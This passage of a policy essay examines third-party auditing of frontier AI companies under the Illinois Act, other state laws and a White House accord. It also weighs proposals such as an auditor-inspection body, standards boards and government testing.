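The audit covers compliance with the Act's main section, which requires a published safety framework, reports on new models and truthful statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, theft of model weights and risks from internal use, but the company largely decides how strict to be. The auditor does not have to test any models. The requirements to have a framework and to hire an auditor both take effect on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may have little history to examine.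 The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions. The two state offices can ask for access to the report, but this too is "with redactions". The Act exempts any unredacted reports and auditors' papers the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. Its drafters therefore apparently expected the state to hold such documents sometimes, but they did not give it a clear right to demand them.

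The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which is an improvement on this autumn's negotiations. But the company may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Without notes, an auditor can't build a file that another auditor could follow. The Act requires the company to keep the unredacted report for five years after it withdraws the model, but does not require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers.

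Suppose a company commits in its framework to have two managers approve every internal release, but skips this for three of its 11 releases. If a careful auditor reports the lapse, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation, because a company that breaks its own framework violates the Act. A careless auditor might check only one release, find two signatures and report substantial compliance. The Act doesn't penalize that auditor, let members of the public sue under it, or require anyone to read the auditor's file.

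### Other states and Congress

Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York have no comparable audit requirement. But according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a new Californian law creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A second law has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check AI developers. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend how to license such bodies, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition is optimistic about these measures, but it campaigns for AI legislation and gave advice on some of them.

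Illinois will require companies to buy audits without vetting the auditors. California will register auditors, but it will not require frontier companies to hire them. Registration is also weaker than licensing, because it identifies auditors without necessarily testing their competence.

Congress has not passed an audit requirement. A discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Newer bills have followed, but none is law. The Illinois Act lets a developer follow a federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Companies therefore would not be able to use a weaker federal law to avoid the audit, unless Congress overrode the state law.

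### What the six companies promised

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (SpaceX in the December pledges) signed the White House accord on 29 September. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of control. The company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside "auditor or evaluator" also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Large banks have a similar arrangement, but they also have a regulator.

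President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members.

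The companies agreed on dates on 3 December, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. According to Stan, the companies only "aim" to have the independent board committee meet by 31 January. Managers will therefore probably choose the auditor before the committee meets to review compliance. At American listed companies, independent directors choose the financial auditor.

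Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, should know this. He ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when it supervised the PCAOB and fined KPMG over the leaked inspection lists.

| | Illinois, from 2028 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | A competent third party with access to frontier safety experts | An external auditor or evaluator, with no stated qualifications |
| Independence | No financial interest in either direction, no fee that depends on the result | Required but undefined |
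| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the Act and the company's own framework; internal controls | Whether the company's controls work |
| Who sees the report | The public and the state, with the company's redactions | The board committee; no duty to publish |
| If the company does nothing | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Embarrassment |
| Who inspects the auditor | Nobody | Nobody |

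Desai criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep the promise with either a thorough examination or a short visit from a friendly consultant. The criticism is correct, and easy to check because the accord is only about a page long. But Desai's firm, Schellman, would gain customers if the accord required accreditation, which is a reason to be careful about the remedy. If minimum qualifications required the accreditations that certification firms already hold, they could exclude a group like METR, which knows far more than those firms about testing frontier models.

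### Candidates for the inspector's job

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay well and move faster than a government department. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until it exists, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. Several co-authors work for organisations that such a body would inspect, which makes the proposal more credible than if it came only from people who would run it.

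AI audits are easier to inspect than financial audits because there are so few of them. Suppose an auditor can save $150,000 by skipping tests. If inspectors read one audit in ten and always notice skipped tests, the fine has to exceed $1.5 million to make skipping unprofitable, and that could bankrupt a small nonprofit. If they read every audit, a fine of just over $150,000 is enough. With six companies, inspecting every audit is affordable. If rechecking each one cost a quarter as much as an AAL-1 audit, the total would be at most $900,000 a year, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of an AAL-1 audit. Illinois could collect the money through its Act, which already charges large developers for the cost of administering it, but legislators would first have to give somebody the duty to inspect.

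In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent board to write and keep revising the rules for audits. They distinguish standards for AI systems from standards for auditing them, and argue that any fixed list of tests soon becomes useless. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to read and create images, so a test written for the first version would have missed most of what the last one could do. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a company builds its models and whether its staff feel able to object, as inspectors do in nuclear power and aviation, and they want the public involved throughout.

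A board like this would help define "generally accepted auditing standards", which is now a vague phrase in the Illinois Act. It would also need inspectors to find the auditor who checked one release out of 11. American accountants had detailed standards long before Enron, and Andersen's main problem was that nobody independent made it follow them.

Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme with different tiers and endorsements for particular subjects. This suits a field in which nobody is good at everything. SecureBio might qualify for biological risks, a security firm for protecting model weights and an accounting firm for internal controls, and a company could hire all three as a team. It is hard to decide who should set the first exam, because existing evaluators could write it to suit themselves and outsiders may test the wrong skills. Accreditors could reduce this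 problem by planting known faults in a model or a set of records and counting how many each applicant finds.

The Californian and Virginian laws are based on licensing private verifiers, which could build capacity faster than a government agency. The risk is that verifiers will compete for customers by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had official recognition from the SEC and took fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Before 2008, they gave top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities that later collapsed. Licensing protects the public only if the state revokes the licences of verifiers that are too lenient.

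**Testing by governments.** The government could also test models itself instead of relying on private auditors. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that by May the US testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. An executive order in June asked companies for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). But the order rules out mandatory licensing, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish the framework for the tests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Outsiders can't check the government's testers if they can't read the method.

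Government testers would be more useful checking private auditors than replacing them. They could repeat the tests behind one or two findings from each audit, without warning. They have the security clearances for dangerous subjects and don't need to win the company's next contract. An inspecting body could read the files and leave the repeat tests to the government testers. Of the five proposals, I would start with that combination, and add a standards board once the inspectors have seen which rules auditors interpret differently.

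### Whether to require audits before anyone can check them

The case for requiring audits now is that the profession will not grow without customers. Firms won't train auditors for a market of six companies that can choose whether to be audited, and nobody can write good standards without seeing a few dozen real audits. An early audit can also find simple failures, such as a missing approval, even if it would miss a sophisticated deception. A requirement also gives auditors access that the company can't withdraw after a disagreement.

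Against this, Manheim and colleagues argue that current approaches can be actively harmful, because companies can use weak audits for "safety-washing", making themselves look safer than they are. The danger is greatest if other people stop paying attention. Suppose that customers, journalists and employees would catch half of a company's serious problems without any audit. Once the company has a clean report they relax and catch only 30 percent. If the audit finds a share d of the problems, and the two kinds of checking are independent, the share that everyone misses is

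(1 − 0.3) × (1 − d)

With d at 0.2, this is 56 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent without an audit, and with d at 0.5 it is 35 percent. The audit does more good than harm only if d is above about 0.29. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured d for AI audits, but they show that a bad audit can be worse than none even if it never raises a false alarm. Improving the audit can make it do more good than harm, and so can telling people plainly how little it covers so that they don't relax.

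Both sides can cite history. In Gujarat, requiring audits achieved very little by itself, but because the audits already existed, the regulator and the researchers could test a better arrangement. In the United States, listed companies have needed audits since the 1930s, but independent inspection of those audits began only in 2003, after a scandal, so requiring audits now and improving them later can mean waiting about 70 years for the improvement.

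I think the Illinois requirement is worth having, provided that legislators fix it before AI has a scandal like Enron's. They have until January 2028, and the most important changes are small. The Act could let auditors take notes and store them securely on site for seven years, give the attorney general the unredacted report, and make auditors liable for signing without evidence. It could also pay for someone to recheck part of every audit. The six companies in the accord could include the same terms in the contracts they are due to sign this month.
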